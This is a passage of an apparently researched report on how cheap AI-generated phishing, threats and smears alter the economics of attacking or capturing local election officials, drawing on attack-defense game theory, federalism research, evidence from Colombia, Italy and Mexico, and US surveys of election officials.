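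Software has made this kind of research much cheaper. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) put the cost of an automated tailored attack at $0.34, only nine cents more than a generic one. In the Braunschweig experiment, a tailored email cost $0.03, though the two figures may not cover the same expenses.

Suppose skilled labor costs $30 an hour and one click in a hundred gives the attacker something useful. The human expert in Braunschweig spent seven minutes on each message, which comes to $3.50, and had a click rate of about 24%. Each message therefore has a 0.24% chance of success, so the attack pays only if an office is worth more than about $1,450 to the attacker. The automated emails had a click rate of about 10%, which gives a 0.1% chance of success, and they pay for any office worth more than $30, including a $200 office that the expert could not have attacked at a profit.

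Those dollar amounts are only illustrations, because the wage and the share of clicks that are useful are guesses, and the click rates come from one university. The ratio between the two thresholds is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how many clicks are useful. The cost fell by a factor of 117 and the click rate by a factor of only 2.4, so the minimum value that makes an office worth attacking fell by a factor of about 50.

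Paying a person to check the software's work doesn't seem worthwhile either. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), a later report on Heiding and colleagues' experiment, gives click rates of 56% for AI-written emails that a person had helped with and 54% for fully automated ones. The groups were so small that this difference could easily be chance, and even if it's real, it wouldn't cover much of a wage.

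Cheap attacks also reduce the need to choose targets well. In one of Herley's examples, one target in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. The attacker therefore needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the profitable targets as among the rest. A positive mammogram, by comparison, is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. If each attempt costs 1/117 as much, one success in about 2,300 attempts is enough, and the sign needs to be only about four times as common.

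In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) expect that language models will free attackers from having to choose between attacking a few targets thoroughly and many targets crudely. They point out that the models' mistakes do little to prevent this. If 10% of an attacker's attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses about 10% of the proceeds.

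Their model also includes the cost of developing an attack, which still gives small institutions some protection. In the example above, attacking an office worth $200 brings an expected profit of 17 cents. Attacking 10,000 such offices would bring $1,700, enough to pay a programmer for only a short time. But the attacker could use the same software against school districts, clinics and small businesses, so the profits from election offices wouldn't have to cover the whole development cost.

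Attackers with political aims may gain nothing from a single office. If they need at least *k* of *n* offices, the attack pays when the chance of getting that many, times the value of the outcome, exceeds the cost of attacking all *n*. Sending tailored messages to 100 offices costs $350 by hand and $3 by software. If each office has a 5% chance of falling and any one is enough, the outcome must be worth about $352 to the attacker to justify the attack by hand, but only about $3 to justify it by software. If the attacker needs a majority, the attack isn't worth the money at either price. Cheap attacks are therefore much more dangerous to weakest-link systems than to systems that require a majority, provided that the offices fail independently and the attacker tries only once.

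### Games of attack and defense

Varian also considers a contest in which the defender, as well as the attacker, chooses how much effort to make. The outcome depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender does, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attacks. If the attacker does, the attacks continue and the defender has to make the greatest possible effort. Suppose a unit of effort costs each side $30, and winning is worth $3,000 to a clerk and $1,000 to an attacker. The ratios are 1% and 3%, so the attacker gives up. If software cuts the attacker's cost to 25 cents, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.025%, and the clerk has to make the greatest possible effort against continuing attacks. AI may lower the clerk's cost too, but in this example that cost would have to fall by a factor of more than 40 before the attacker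 gave up again.

An attacker who needs only one of several targets can concentrate on one or spread the effort around, and it isn't obvious which is better. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) tested this with 96 students at Purdue University. In each round, an attacker and a defender secretly divided tokens among four targets. The attacker won by taking at least one target, and the defender won by holding all four. Neither side got back the tokens it spent.

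In one version, whoever put more tokens on a target won it. In theory, the attacker should strike at most one target, chosen at random, with a random amount of force. The students did so in 81% to 89% of rounds. In the other version, more tokens only improved a player's chance of winning the target. In theory, the attacker should then strike all four, but attackers struck at most one slightly more than half the time. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally concentrate on the number of targets they need.

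The attacker's incentives also mattered in the experiment. When the prize for a successful attack doubled from 40 tokens to 80, attackers' success rate rose from 33% to 68% in the first version and from 51% to 68% in the second. The researchers expect a cut in the attacker's costs to work the same way as a larger prize, but they didn't test that.

Some defenders responded to the larger prize by giving up, and in the first version all four targets were left undefended in 30% of rounds. The theoretical figure is 1 − *D*/(*n* × *A*), where *n* is the number of targets, *D* and *A* are the values of winning to the defender and the attacker, and *n* × *A* is greater than *D*. With *D* = 200, *A* = 80 and four targets, that is 37.5%. Cutting the attacker's costs to a tenth would raise it to 94%, and having 100 targets instead of four would raise it to 97.5%. A defender who must hold every target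 has little reason to spend anything once holding them all becomes too expensive. This result applies best to a central agency that pays for everyone's security. A county clerk would still want to protect the county's own records, whatever happened elsewhere.

The advantage shifts to the defender when saving one target is enough. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, show that an attacker must then strike every target in the group. Keeping copies of the voter list in several places gives the defender this advantage, as long as officials can identify a single clean copy and restore the others from it.

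Grossklags and colleagues analyze an attacker who takes only the least protected office. In this "weakest target" game, an office is safe if it is slightly better protected than the weakest one, so each office tries to stay just ahead of the others. The race has no stable end, because if every office reached the same level of protection, they would all be the weakest and the attacker would take them all. In a variant where full protection can stop the attacker, it is stable for every office to be fully protected only if this costs none of them more than self-insurance. One office with unusually high protection costs is enough to restart the race.

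A central planner could save most of this money by leaving one office unprotected but with good backups, which Grossklags and colleagues call a sacrificial lamb, while the others spend almost nothing. A state could not decently do this to a real county, but it could set up a decoy, such as an email account for a clerk who doesn't exist, and watch who writes to it.

Being harder to attack than other offices protects an office only if the attacker has a reason to stop at the weakest one. At three cents a target, the attacker has hardly any reason to stop, so offices that were safe for this reason no longer are.

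### Learning, warning and repair

In these models, the attacker tries each office once, officials can't learn or warn each other, and an office that falls stays down. The first assumption is especially doubtful when attacks are cheap. Suppose an attacker tries all 100 offices twenty times, with an independent 5% chance of success at each attempt. Each office then has a 64% chance of falling, and the attacker wins a majority more than 99% of the time. At three cents a message, the campaign costs $60. The safety of majorities depends on *p* staying well below one half, and enough independent retries will push *p* above one half.

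However, retries are unlikely to be independent. If 5% of clerks would fall for almost anything and the rest for nothing, the nineteen extra rounds gain the attacker nothing. Real officials are somewhere between this case and full independence, and they may become more suspicious with each failed attempt. The attacker can also learn which messages get answers and change the trick each time.

Warnings between offices could help even more. In Francia and colleagues' survey, participants said they would report about 16% of the most heavily tailored emails. If officials reported at that rate, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the first 20 recipients would report the attack. But software can send all the messages at once, so a warning helps only the officials who haven't yet opened theirs. It also has to describe the trick in general terms, because the next clerk's email will have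 different wording.

Repair limits the damage when warning fails. Suppose each of five offices falls, on average, a year after its last recovery. If recovery takes a week, an office is down about 2% of the time, and the chance that three or more are down on a given day is about 0.006%. If recovery takes three months, that chance is about 6%. Quick repair can therefore hinder an attacker who needs several offices at once as much as strong resistance can.

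Some damage is easier to reverse than other damage. Banks can cancel most fraudulent transfers. According to Herley, thieves with stolen passwords therefore need accomplices to move the money out of reach, and a shortage of accomplices limits the thefts more than the supply of passwords does. Similarly, election officials who have paper ballots can recount the votes if someone tampers with the reported totals. But they can't take back a clerk's home address once it is public, or make the clerk return after resigning.

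## What has research on federalism found about the capture of local officials?

The models of attack and defense treat an official as a part that fails with some probability. But officials choose whether to take a bribe or give in to a threat, and capable people choose whether to hold the office. Research on federalism, the sharing of power between a national government and smaller ones, examines these choices, and some of its findings support each side of the argument over dividing authority.

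### The case for dividing authority

James Madison made the classic case for dividing power in the *Federalist* papers, essays from 1787 and 1788 supporting the new American Constitution. In No. 51 he described a republic that divides power first between the national government and the states, and then among the branches of each. He called this a "double security" for the people's rights, because the two levels of government would control each other while each also controlled itself. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" because he thought officials needed a personal motive to resist one another as well as written rules.

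Federalist No. 10 is more awkward for supporters of local control. It discusses factions, which are groups united by an interest or passion that conflicts with other people's rights or the common good. Madison argued that a large republic contains so many factions that none can easily form a majority, and that a leader who inflamed one state would struggle to inflame the rest. But he also wrote that a smaller society has fewer competing interests, so a majority can more easily form and oppress everyone else. Dividing a country into states therefore leaves people exposed to a faction in their own state, even though it protects the nation as a whole.

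In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau defended overlapping government agencies, which reformers commonly regarded as waste. He argued from engineering, where duplicate parts can make a reliable system out of unreliable ones. He had been through an emergency landing in which the pilot used the aircraft's other controls to make up for a faulty rudder, and he saw federalism and the separation of powers as similar safety features. Like the reliability formulas, his argument assumes that failures are independent. It also concerns accidental failures, whereas an attacker who has disabled one official can go on to the backup.

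Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied the word "polycentric" to American cities in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). They thought that the many separate governments around a big city, which critics saw as chaos, could compete, buy services from each other and settle their disputes, and that each service could have a government of the right size. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this idea by comparing policing in Indianapolis neighborhoods with policing in similar communities nearby that ran their own small departments. The small departments generally served residents better. Later studies of other cities gave similar results for patrols and emergency calls, though larger organizations had an advantage in specialized work such as crime laboratories.

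Those studies measured service quality in places where police chiefs were not being murdered. In her later work on how communities manage forests and fisheries, Ostrom listed "local tyrannies" among the weaknesses of polycentric systems, because a local elite may write the rules for its own benefit.

In *The Robust Federation* (2009), the political scientist Jenna Bednar asks how federations survive when their members have many reasons to cheat. A national government can encroach on the states, and the states can neglect their duties or push costs onto each other. Courts, voters, political parties, the structure of the national government and the threat of retaliation all discourage cheating, but each does so imperfectly. Bednar argues that a federation is stable if these safeguards together cover every kind of cheating, if mild penalties are used for small offenses and severe ones are kept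 in reserve, and if the safeguards overlap enough for one to make up for another's failure. She writes about governments that overstep their powers, but her reasoning also applies to capture, since a town with a captured mayor needs a prosecutor or auditor whom the same attacker hasn't reached.

### Why small governments may be easier to capture

The economists Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee modeled Madison's worry about small societies in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000). In the model, two parties compete for votes. Some voters know the parties' policies and choose between them, while others respond to campaign spending. A wealthy, organized group pays for the campaigns and gets favorable policies in return. The group has more influence over policy when fewer voters are well informed and when its own members are better organized.

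Both conditions may be worse in a small place. Few reporters cover a county board, and a handful of landowners or employers who all know each other can easily pool their money. But voters may know more about a mayor they meet in the street than about a distant minister. Bardhan and Mookherjee concluded that theory can't establish which level of government is more prone to capture, and that the answer will differ from place to place.

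The arguments for and against dividing authority rest on different assumptions about how much influence costs. Madison assumed that a faction would have to organize separately in each state. In Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, the group that captures a government has enough at stake to pay for campaigns there, and in a small town that group is usually local. Dividing authority multiplies an attacker's costs only if influencing each additional official costs about as much as influencing the first. With software, each additional official adds little to the cost, so distant attackers may now target officials who once had to worry only about local elites.

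The arguments also depend on different kinds of independence. Landau assumes that failures have no common cause, Madison that officials are rivals, and Bednar that at least one safeguard is beyond the attacker's reach. The Ostroms assume that governments are separate but can work together. Rivalry and cooperation can conflict, as they did in Mexico, with terrible results for mayors.

### Bribes and threats

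Most economic models of political influence include only money. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) added threats. The title means "silver or lead?", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and other officials.

The model has two stages. In the first, people decide whether to seek public office. Each person has an ability *a* and could earn *a* in a private job. If holding office is worth *V*, everyone whose ability is at most *V* applies, and the recruiter picks the most able applicant, whose ability is therefore *V*. If nobody interferes with the official, *V* equals the wage, *w*.

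In the second stage, a pressure group wants a favor worth *π* from the official. It offers a bribe *b* and threatens a punishment *p*. Doing the favor costs the official *c*, which covers a bad conscience, the trouble of keeping the secret and the risk of getting caught. An official who agrees ends up with *w* + *b* − *c*, and one who refuses ends up with *w* − *p*. The official agrees if

*b* + *p* ≥ *c*.

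The group offers no more than it has to, so the bribe and the threat add up to *c*, and a larger threat lets the group pay a smaller bribe. Officials end up with *w* − *p* whether they accept or refuse, so even those who take the bribe are worse off than if the group had never approached them.

Some officials can't accept a bribe, because they are incorruptible or because somebody is watching them. Let *γ* be the probability that the official can accept. With probability *γ*, the threat works, and the group pays the bribe but spends nothing on punishment. With probability 1 − *γ*, it has to carry out the punishment.

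An invented example shows what happens when threats become cheaper. Let *w* be 20, *c* be 10 and *γ* be one half, and let a bribe of size *b* cost the group *b*², so large bribes are disproportionately hard to arrange. The cost of a threat also rises with the square of its size.

| | Bribe | Threat | Smallest favor worth pursuing | Value of office, and so the official's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
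| Threats are impossible | 10 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Threats cost as much as bribes | 5 | 5 | 50 | 15 |
| Threats cost a ninth as much | 1 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

As threats become easier to make, the group pays smaller bribes and threatens more severe harm. It also pursues small favors that weren't worth the trouble before, so more officials face an offer. Holding office becomes less valuable, so able people stay in private jobs. Dal Bó and colleagues prove that these results hold generally in their model. They conclude that violence, corruption and incompetent officials will tend to occur together.

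In a further version of the model, less able officials enforce the law less effectively, which makes threats even easier to make and drives away more of the able candidates. A country can remain in this condition indefinitely, but a temporary crackdown might be enough to get it out.

The model has only one official, but it can be extended to the division of authority. Suppose that one office controls favors worth 300, and a reform splits it into ten offices that control 30 each. In the first two rows of the table, the group would have pursued the single office, but after the reform none of the ten is worth pursuing. In the last row, all ten are worth pursuing. The reform still cuts the group's expected profit from 145 to 100, because the group has to pay for ten approaches, but it also puts ten officials under threat instead of one.

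Dal Bó and colleagues count smear campaigns in the press and legal harassment, such as baseless lawsuits and investigations, as punishment alongside violence. In their account, threats become cheaper when it costs less to hire thugs, influence the media or manipulate the courts. Software that writes plausible complaints and accusations makes threats cheaper in this sense. Dal Bó and colleagues note that a false accusation might backfire by suggesting that its target is honest, but it remains effective as long as the public can't tell whether it came from the pressure group or from an honest source.

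The model also assumes that the official believes the group will carry out its threats. The guerrilla group FARC met this condition in Colombia in 2002, when it demanded the resignation of 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors. Two months later, it had killed two of the threatened mayors, and 222, almost half, had resigned. A former guerrilla who had become a political analyst called the tactic "tremendously cheap and efficient".

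### Higher pay and more attacks in Italy

A common remedy for bribery is to pay officials better. In *Plata y Plomo* (2023; final version February 2026), Pulejo and Querubín studied the effects of higher pay when criminals can also use violence.

In Italy, a mayor's pay depends on the town's population. During the study period, mayors of towns with 3,000 to 5,000 residents earned €1,953 a month, while those in towns just above 5,000 earned €2,511, or 28.6% more. The other members of the town's cabinet got a much larger raise, from about €391 to €1,256. Towns with 4,900 and 5,100 residents should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden jump in attacks at the cutoff is probably due to the pay. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

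The data on attacks came from Avviso Pubblico, an Italian nonprofit that collects news reports of violence and intimidation against public officials. Pulejo and Querubín excluded angry outbursts by ordinary citizens, which left 2,464 criminal attacks from 2014 to 2020. About 45% were threats, and most of the rest were attacks on property. About one in ten was a shooting or physical assault, and there was one homicide.

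*Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (American Economic Association, 2026) found that cabinets just above the cutoff were 6.3 percentage points more likely to suffer at least one attack over the period. The spread in the data implies that only about 5% of cabinets just below the cutoff suffered one, so the raise roughly doubled the risk. The exact size of the increase is uncertain, since the margin of error for the working paper's almost identical estimate runs from about 1 to 12 points.

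Several checks support the connection with pay. Town councillors, who got no raise at 5,000 residents, suffered no more attacks above the cutoff than below it. Attacks by ordinary citizens didn't increase above the cutoff either, so the better-paid politicians weren't simply less popular. Some other rules change at 5,000 residents, including the experience required of a town's auditors, but Pulejo and Querubín found little sign that these changes explained the results.

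Contracting was also cleaner under the better-paid cabinets. They invited more companies to bid, and they were less likely to set a contract's value just below the level at which stricter monitoring begins. The winning companies also subcontracted less of the work, and subcontracting is a common way of paying off a corrupt deal in Italy. Bribes in Italian public contracting were often only €2,000 to €3,000, so even a modest raise might make them less tempting.

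Higher pay seems to have improved contracting by making existing officials less willing to take bribes, rather than by attracting better candidates. Mayors above and below the cutoff had similar backgrounds, and when Pulejo and Querubín followed the same mayors over time, contracting improved only after a new census raised their pay. Criminals turned from bribery to intimidation. In the final version of their paper, Pulejo and Querubín report that the effects of higher pay subside after three years. Perhaps the intimidation eventually works, or officials get used to the money.

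These results make it hard to measure capture by counting attacks. In the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, the group punishes only officials who refuse. A town with no attacks may have an honest government that nobody has approached, or a captured one that gives the criminals everything they want.

### The killing of Mexico's mayors

Trejo and Ley (2019), in *High-Profile Criminal Violence*, counted 64 mayors murdered by Mexican drug cartels from 2007 to 2012, along with 45 other municipal officials, 15 state officials, 25 party activists and 7 candidates. Including attempted murders, kidnappings and public death threats, they counted 311 attacks, in 9.6% of the country's 2,457 municipalities. They didn't count private threats, so we can't tell from their data how many mayors the cartels frightened into obedience.

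The killings were puzzling because cartels usually prefer bribery, which attracts less attention. Trejo and Ley argued that the cartels wanted to govern territory. Attacks increased around local elections, when a new government was about to take office, and spread to neighboring municipalities, which gave a cartel control of a continuous area. Another explanation was that wars between cartels had left them short of money and protection, which they then took from local governments by force, but Trejo and Ley found that this accounted for too little of the violence.

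The cartels also concentrated on local officials whose party opposed the national government. A cartel risks much less by killing a mayor if the national government is reluctant to send the army after the killers. *Mexico's Forgotten Mayors* (2023), a study by the conflict research organization International Crisis Group, describes the same pattern. National authorities tended to offer troops and cooperation to places run by the president's party and often withheld them elsewhere. Under Felipe Calderón, president from 2006 to 2012, the rate of killings linked to organized crime was 36% higher in municipalities run by one opposition party than in those run by his own, and 135% higher in those run by another. These are simple comparisons, and the opposition may have governed more dangerous places to begin with.

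In Mexico, the rivalry between governments that Madison had hoped would keep them honest gave the national government a reason to leave its opponents unprotected. For most of the twentieth century, a single party ruled at every level, and criminal groups largely followed its informal rules. That system broke down when opposition parties began to win states and towns, and criminals directed their violence at the most vulnerable level of government. Independence from the national government protects elections from a president who wants to rig them, but it also removed the mayors' main defense against cartels.

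Being allied with the president's party doesn't guarantee a mayor's safety. In July 2026 gunmen killed Valentín Lavín, the mayor of Temoac and an ally of President Claudia Sheinbaum's party, inside the town hall. He had survived an armed attack in January, according to CBS News' *Mexico mayor killed in town hall months after surviving assassination attempt* (2026). One case doesn't refute a pattern across hundreds of attacks, but Trejo and Ley's data are from a period when a different party was in power, and the pattern may have changed.

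*Mexico has seen 14 mayors killed since Sheinbaum took office* (Rodríguez, 2026) counts Lavín as the fourteenth mayor killed since October 2024, when her term began. *This mayor crusaded against cartels in Mexico* (Janetsky and Pesce, 2026) counts at least 13 by the end of October 2026, compared with 23 sitting mayors killed during the previous president's six years. On those figures, the yearly rate has risen by about 70%, though the numbers are small enough that some of the increase could be chance. Killers also target officials below the mayor. *Suman ya 15 miembros de cabildo asesinados en un año* (Gallegos, 2026) counts 15 members of municipal governments murdered between November 2025 and November 2026.

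These counts are hard to reconcile. *Organized Crime, Local Politicians, and State Capacity* (Lee, 2026) reports at least 85 murdered mayors since 2000, while other counts are 64 in six years and at least 36 since late 2018. Some counts include former mayors and mayors-elect, which may explain part of the difference. By any of these counts, murder is rare for an individual mayor. Thirteen killings in two years among about 2,470 mayors is a risk of roughly one in 380 a year.

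Lee studied how the murder of a mayor affects a town. Towns where gunmen kill the mayor are likely to differ from other towns in many ways, so he compared them with towns where the mayor survived an attempt uninjured. Tax collection fell by about 29% over the six years after a killing, relative to the comparison towns. Towns also shifted spending from basic services to construction, where criminals can more easily take a share.

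Most of this damage seems to have come from losing the mayor rather than from the shock of the violence. The gap narrowed when Lee used comparison towns that had also gone without their mayor for some time. It was widest where mayors were killed in the last year of their three-year terms, when they were deeply involved in running the town. Paralyzing a local government can therefore do serious damage even if the attacker never controls the official or the successor.

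Protecting local officials also takes many guards. After gunmen killed Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan, during the Day of the Dead celebrations in 2025, his partner, Grecia Quiroz, succeeded him. Janetsky and Pesce report that 60 federally appointed bodyguards now escort her around the clock. Giving every Mexican mayor the same protection would take about 148,000 guards. Mexico's entire National Guard, the federal force responsible for public security, had about 100,000 members in 2020.

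### Taking the police away from mayors

Mexico's national governments responded to local capture mainly by taking power away from local governments. In 2009 federal forces arrested 30 state and municipal officials in Michoacán accused of working with a criminal group. Within two years the authorities had released all 30, for lack of evidence and because of complaints about unfair procedure. After the arrests, President Calderón encouraged mayors to hand their police over to a unified command, usually under the state governor, and by 2012 a quarter of municipalities had signed up.

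The push for central control grew after 43 students from a teacher training college disappeared in the state of Guerrero in 2014. National authorities blamed the mayor of Iguala, the town's police and a criminal gang. President Enrique Peña Nieto proposed to merge about 1,800 municipal police forces into 32 state ones. Congress refused, but his government pursued the same aim through agreements with individual municipalities. His successor, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, had promised to strengthen local police but changed his mind in office, saying he had learned how corrupt they were. He created the National Guard in 2019, and from 2021 federal budgets left out a grant that had paid for police training and crime prevention in violent municipalities.

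International Crisis Group argues that this wasted local governments' knowledge. Municipal officials usually understand local crime best and are the first to see a policy backfire. In August 2022, after a joint operation by the army and state police, a cartel retaliated against mayors, businesses and residents in two states, and the mayors were unprepared. Soldiers generally lacked training in ordinary police work, and central commands paid less attention to theft and assault, which were often residents' main concerns. Local police in several places went on strike because they believed military commanders neglected these crimes.

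Centralization also failed to protect mayors. From 2018 to the start of 2023, 65 local officials were murdered, 20 of them mayors. The public still held mayors responsible for crime, and criminals still had reasons to control town halls, which award contracts and hold information about local businesses. Some mayors gave up their police willingly so they could blame the governor when violence rose.

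National authorities were vulnerable to capture too. An international panel of experts reported in 2022 that soldiers and marines had also colluded with the gangs in the case of the 43 students, and that the attorney general at the time had fabricated evidence. Freeman notes in *Latin American Organized Crime's Real Target* that a former federal security secretary, Genaro García Luna, has since been convicted in the United States of drug trafficking. Mexican experts had warned Crisis Group that a central command would let criminals concentrate on fewer, more powerful officials. In terms of the bribe-and-threat model, centralization raises *π*, the value of the favors one official can do, so a group can afford to spend more on capturing that official.

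Some municipalities kept their own police and signed cooperation agreements with other parts of the state, covering training, intelligence sharing and which force would respond to which emergency. Crisis Group linked these agreements to a 5% fall in homicides overall. Agreements that transferred control of the police to another authority had no statistically detectable effect. The comparison probably makes cooperation look more effective than it was, because the most violent municipalities were more likely to give up their police, and those with corruption cases against the mayor signed fewer agreements of any kind. Cooperation also stopped having a measurable effect under López Obrador, when it had less funding and federal forces had withdrawn.

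Still, the evidence from Mexico is more consistent with Elinor Ostrom's studies of the police than with the argument for a single command. Small forces did useful work that larger ones did badly, but they needed the larger ones for intelligence, training and protection.

### How far the comparison with online harassment goes

Few American clerks have to fear a cartel, and the threats they receive are mostly messages. Three of the findings from Colombia, Italy and Mexico probably still apply to these clerks.

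Attackers can drive people out of office without harming most of them, as the Colombian resignations show. Candidates can also stay away because they expect abuse, whether or not anyone would carry it out. This matters most for posts that pay little, since a town councillor who earns a few hundred dollars a month needs little reason to quit. If Lee is right that the damage comes from losing the person in charge, a resignation may do some of the same harm as a murder, although an official who resigns can give notice and brief a successor.

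The comparison is weakest on credibility. A cartel needs gunmen to kill a mayor and risks a response from the army, which is part of what makes its next threat believable. Sending a message that costs three cents is no evidence that the sender would act on it. If one threat in 100 comes from somebody who would carry it out, and software adds 99 empty threats for every existing one, the share of real threats falls to one in 10,000. A clerk would have good reason to worry less about each message. But the total danger would be the same, and the police would have to search 100 times as many threats to find the serious ones.

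Threats were once more convincing when they included personal details, because a stranger who knew where an official's children went to school had evidently gone to some trouble. When software can find such facts with almost no effort, they are much weaker evidence that the sender is determined. Officials may take a while to learn this, and the facts would still help anyone who did intend violence.

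A threat's credibility matters much less when the message is itself the punishment. A false accusation that reaches an official's neighbors does harm without any violence, and so does a baseless complaint that takes a week to answer. AI makes these punishments easier to carry out as well as easier to threaten. The results of Dal Bó and colleagues therefore apply more directly to smears and baseless complaints than to death threats.

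Capture also requires that the threats stop when the official obeys. A cartel can tell a mayor which company should get a contract, check that it does, and then leave the mayor alone. A crowd of angry strangers can't offer that deal, because none of them can call off the others. An official who gives in to a crowd may get just as many threats the next day, so quitting makes more sense than obeying. But if one attacker controls all the accounts sending the threats, that attacker can stop them as soon as the official complies.

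## What have threats done to American election officials and to elections?

Threats against American election officials became common after the 2020 presidential election, which Donald Trump and many of his supporters falsely claimed he had lost through fraud. Researchers have since surveyed officials about abuse and tracked how many leave their jobs. There is also a record of what happened when officials refused to certify results, when activists flooded offices with paperwork, and when the federal government threatened to prosecute the people counting votes.

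### How many officials report abuse

In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), 32% of officials said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job. The center emailed invitations to 8,760 local officials and received 834 replies between January 27 and February 26, 2026. Its broad definition of abuse included demeaning comments and gestures. Only 14% said that someone had threatened them, according to the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026). Of those, 65% had received a threat in person, most often at the office. So about 9% of all officials had been threatened in person, and making text cheaper to produce does not multiply threats of that kind.

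In the same survey, 63% of officials were concerned that AI would make their job more difficult or dangerous, and 74% said the same of false information online. These answers measure worry rather than experience. An official who gets a well-written threat usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote it.

The share of officials reporting threats, harassment or abuse was 38% in the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025), and it fell six points, to 32%, in less than a year. Each survey has a margin of error of three points, so the drop is a little larger than chance would usually produce. But that margin doesn't account for differences between officials who answer and those who don't, and only about one in ten answered each survey. The center weighted the replies by region and size of jurisdiction, which can't correct for a link between suffering abuse and answering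 a survey about it. If abused officials were twice as likely as others to reply, the true figure for 2026 would be about 19%. If they were half as likely, perhaps because they had learned to ignore emails from strangers, it would be about 48%.

A bias like this largely cancels out of the trend if it stays the same from year to year, but a modest change in it could produce the whole drop. Suppose the true share was 38% in both years, and in 2025 officials replied at a rate of 10% whether or not they had suffered abuse. If the rate among those who had suffered abuse then fell to 7.7%, while everyone else's stayed the same, the 2026 survey would show 32%.

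Turnover also complicates the trend. The survey question, as the center reports it, has no time limit, so an official who answered yes in 2025 should answer yes again in 2026, and the share can fall only if different people are answering. Based on the four-year turnover rate for 2024, about 12% of chief election officials leave in a typical year, so about 9% would have left in the nine months between the surveys. If none of their successors had yet suffered abuse, the share would drop from 38% to about 34% with no improvement for anyone who stayed. If everyone who left had also suffered abuse, it would drop to about 29%. The share could therefore fall because threats are driving people out, so a drop isn't good evidence that the job has become safer.

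### Why more officials leave

The best turnover data come from *Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000-2024*, by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, with Joshua Ferrer and Daniel Thompson of the University of California, Los Angeles. The report identifies who ran elections in 6,290 jurisdictions in every even-numbered year, and counts a change if a different person was in charge four years later. By this measure, turnover was 28% in 2004, 34% in 2020 and 39% in 2022. It reached 41% in 2024, the highest in at least 25 years, according to Parks (2025), *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades*.

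The researchers stress that turnover was rising long before 2020. It had been growing by about 1.6 percentage points every four years, and on that trend it would have reached about 35% in 2022. So of the 11-point rise between 2004 and 2022, about seven points continue the old trend and four are new. Election work had become more complicated, with new federal laws, computerized voter lists and the need to guard against hackers. The workforce had also aged. In 2020 about 74% of officials were at least 50, compared with 63% in surveys from 2004 to 2008. Of those 65 or older in 2020, 62% had left by early 2024.

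These explanations fit the slow rise in small jurisdictions better than the pattern in large ones. In jurisdictions with at least 100,000 voting-age residents, turnover stayed around 35% from 2004 to 2020, then jumped to 46% in 2022. Trump's campaign had directed much of its misinformation at those places. But the pandemic also made 2020 an exhausting election to run, and large offices had the most ballots to process.

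The jump in large jurisdictions also accounts for few of the extra departures. Only 7% of jurisdictions are large, so an 11-point rise there adds less than one point to the national rate. The four points above the trend amount to about 250 departures, roughly 50 of them in large jurisdictions. The rest were in smaller places, where officials report much less harassment. Departures from large jurisdictions affect more voters, however, since about 80% of Americans live in a jurisdiction with at least 100,000 residents.

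Ferrer and Thompson's data allow a more direct test of whether harassment makes people leave. The Bipartisan Policy Center matched the data with a 2023 survey that asked local officials whether they had faced harassment or threats, or knew of someone who had retired because of them. Turnover was similar in places with more and less harassment. The researchers call this a counterweight to the usual view, not the final word. They have good reason to be cautious, because the test could miss people who left over harassment. A clerk who quit over threats in 2021 was no longer there to report them in 2023, and the successor may have faced less harassment.

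Whatever the cause, the departures seem to have done less damage than their number suggests. Parks reports that close to 60% of the replacements had worked in elections before and almost 80% had worked in government. New chiefs in large jurisdictions averaged 11 years in the field. A preliminary analysis found no noticeable fall in voter participation where the chief official had changed. Almost nine in ten voters thought officials had run the 2024 election well. The murder of a Mexican mayor did lasting harm to a town's finances, but an American election office that loses its chief can often promote a deputy. Small offices have fewer people to promote. In a 2020 survey, 34% of jurisdictions had no full-time election staff, and another 17% had the equivalent of one full-time worker.

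### Whom the attackers chose

A 2022 survey cited by the Bipartisan Policy Center found that 20% of officials in jurisdictions with fewer than 25,000 residents reported harassment, compared with 67% in those with more than 250,000. Size alone could produce this gap, even if attackers don't concentrate on prominent offices. If a small jurisdiction has a 20% chance of containing someone who harasses the clerk, one with ten times as many residents has a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Large offices may even get less abuse per resident.

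Geography is better evidence that attackers choose their targets. The FBI received more than 1,000 tips about threats to election workers after June 2021, and judged 11% of them serious enough to investigate. It saw an unusual level of threats in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all states where people had questioned the 2020 results. Most of the people making threats had probably learned of their targets from national news or social media, and had no reason to look up a clerk in a state nobody was arguing about. Tailored attacks on obscure clerks would break that pattern, because software can look up obscure offices as easily as famous ones. But obscurity was never complete protection, since most jurisdictions are small and a threat rate of 20% still means hundreds of small offices.

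One attacker did target election offices across the whole country, by mail. In October 2026 the FBI announced an investigation into suspicious letters to election offices, with an initial count of more than 100, according to Votebeat's *More than 100 suspicious letters sent to election officials* (2026). Investigators later linked over 700 mailings, dating back to 2024, to a single sender. Election officials in every state had reported receiving them in 2024. Federal authorities charged Robin Martin, an Oklahoma City man, the day before the midterms, according to MPR News' *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026). The white powder tested so far was yeast or flour, but the FBI hadn't finished testing all the letters.

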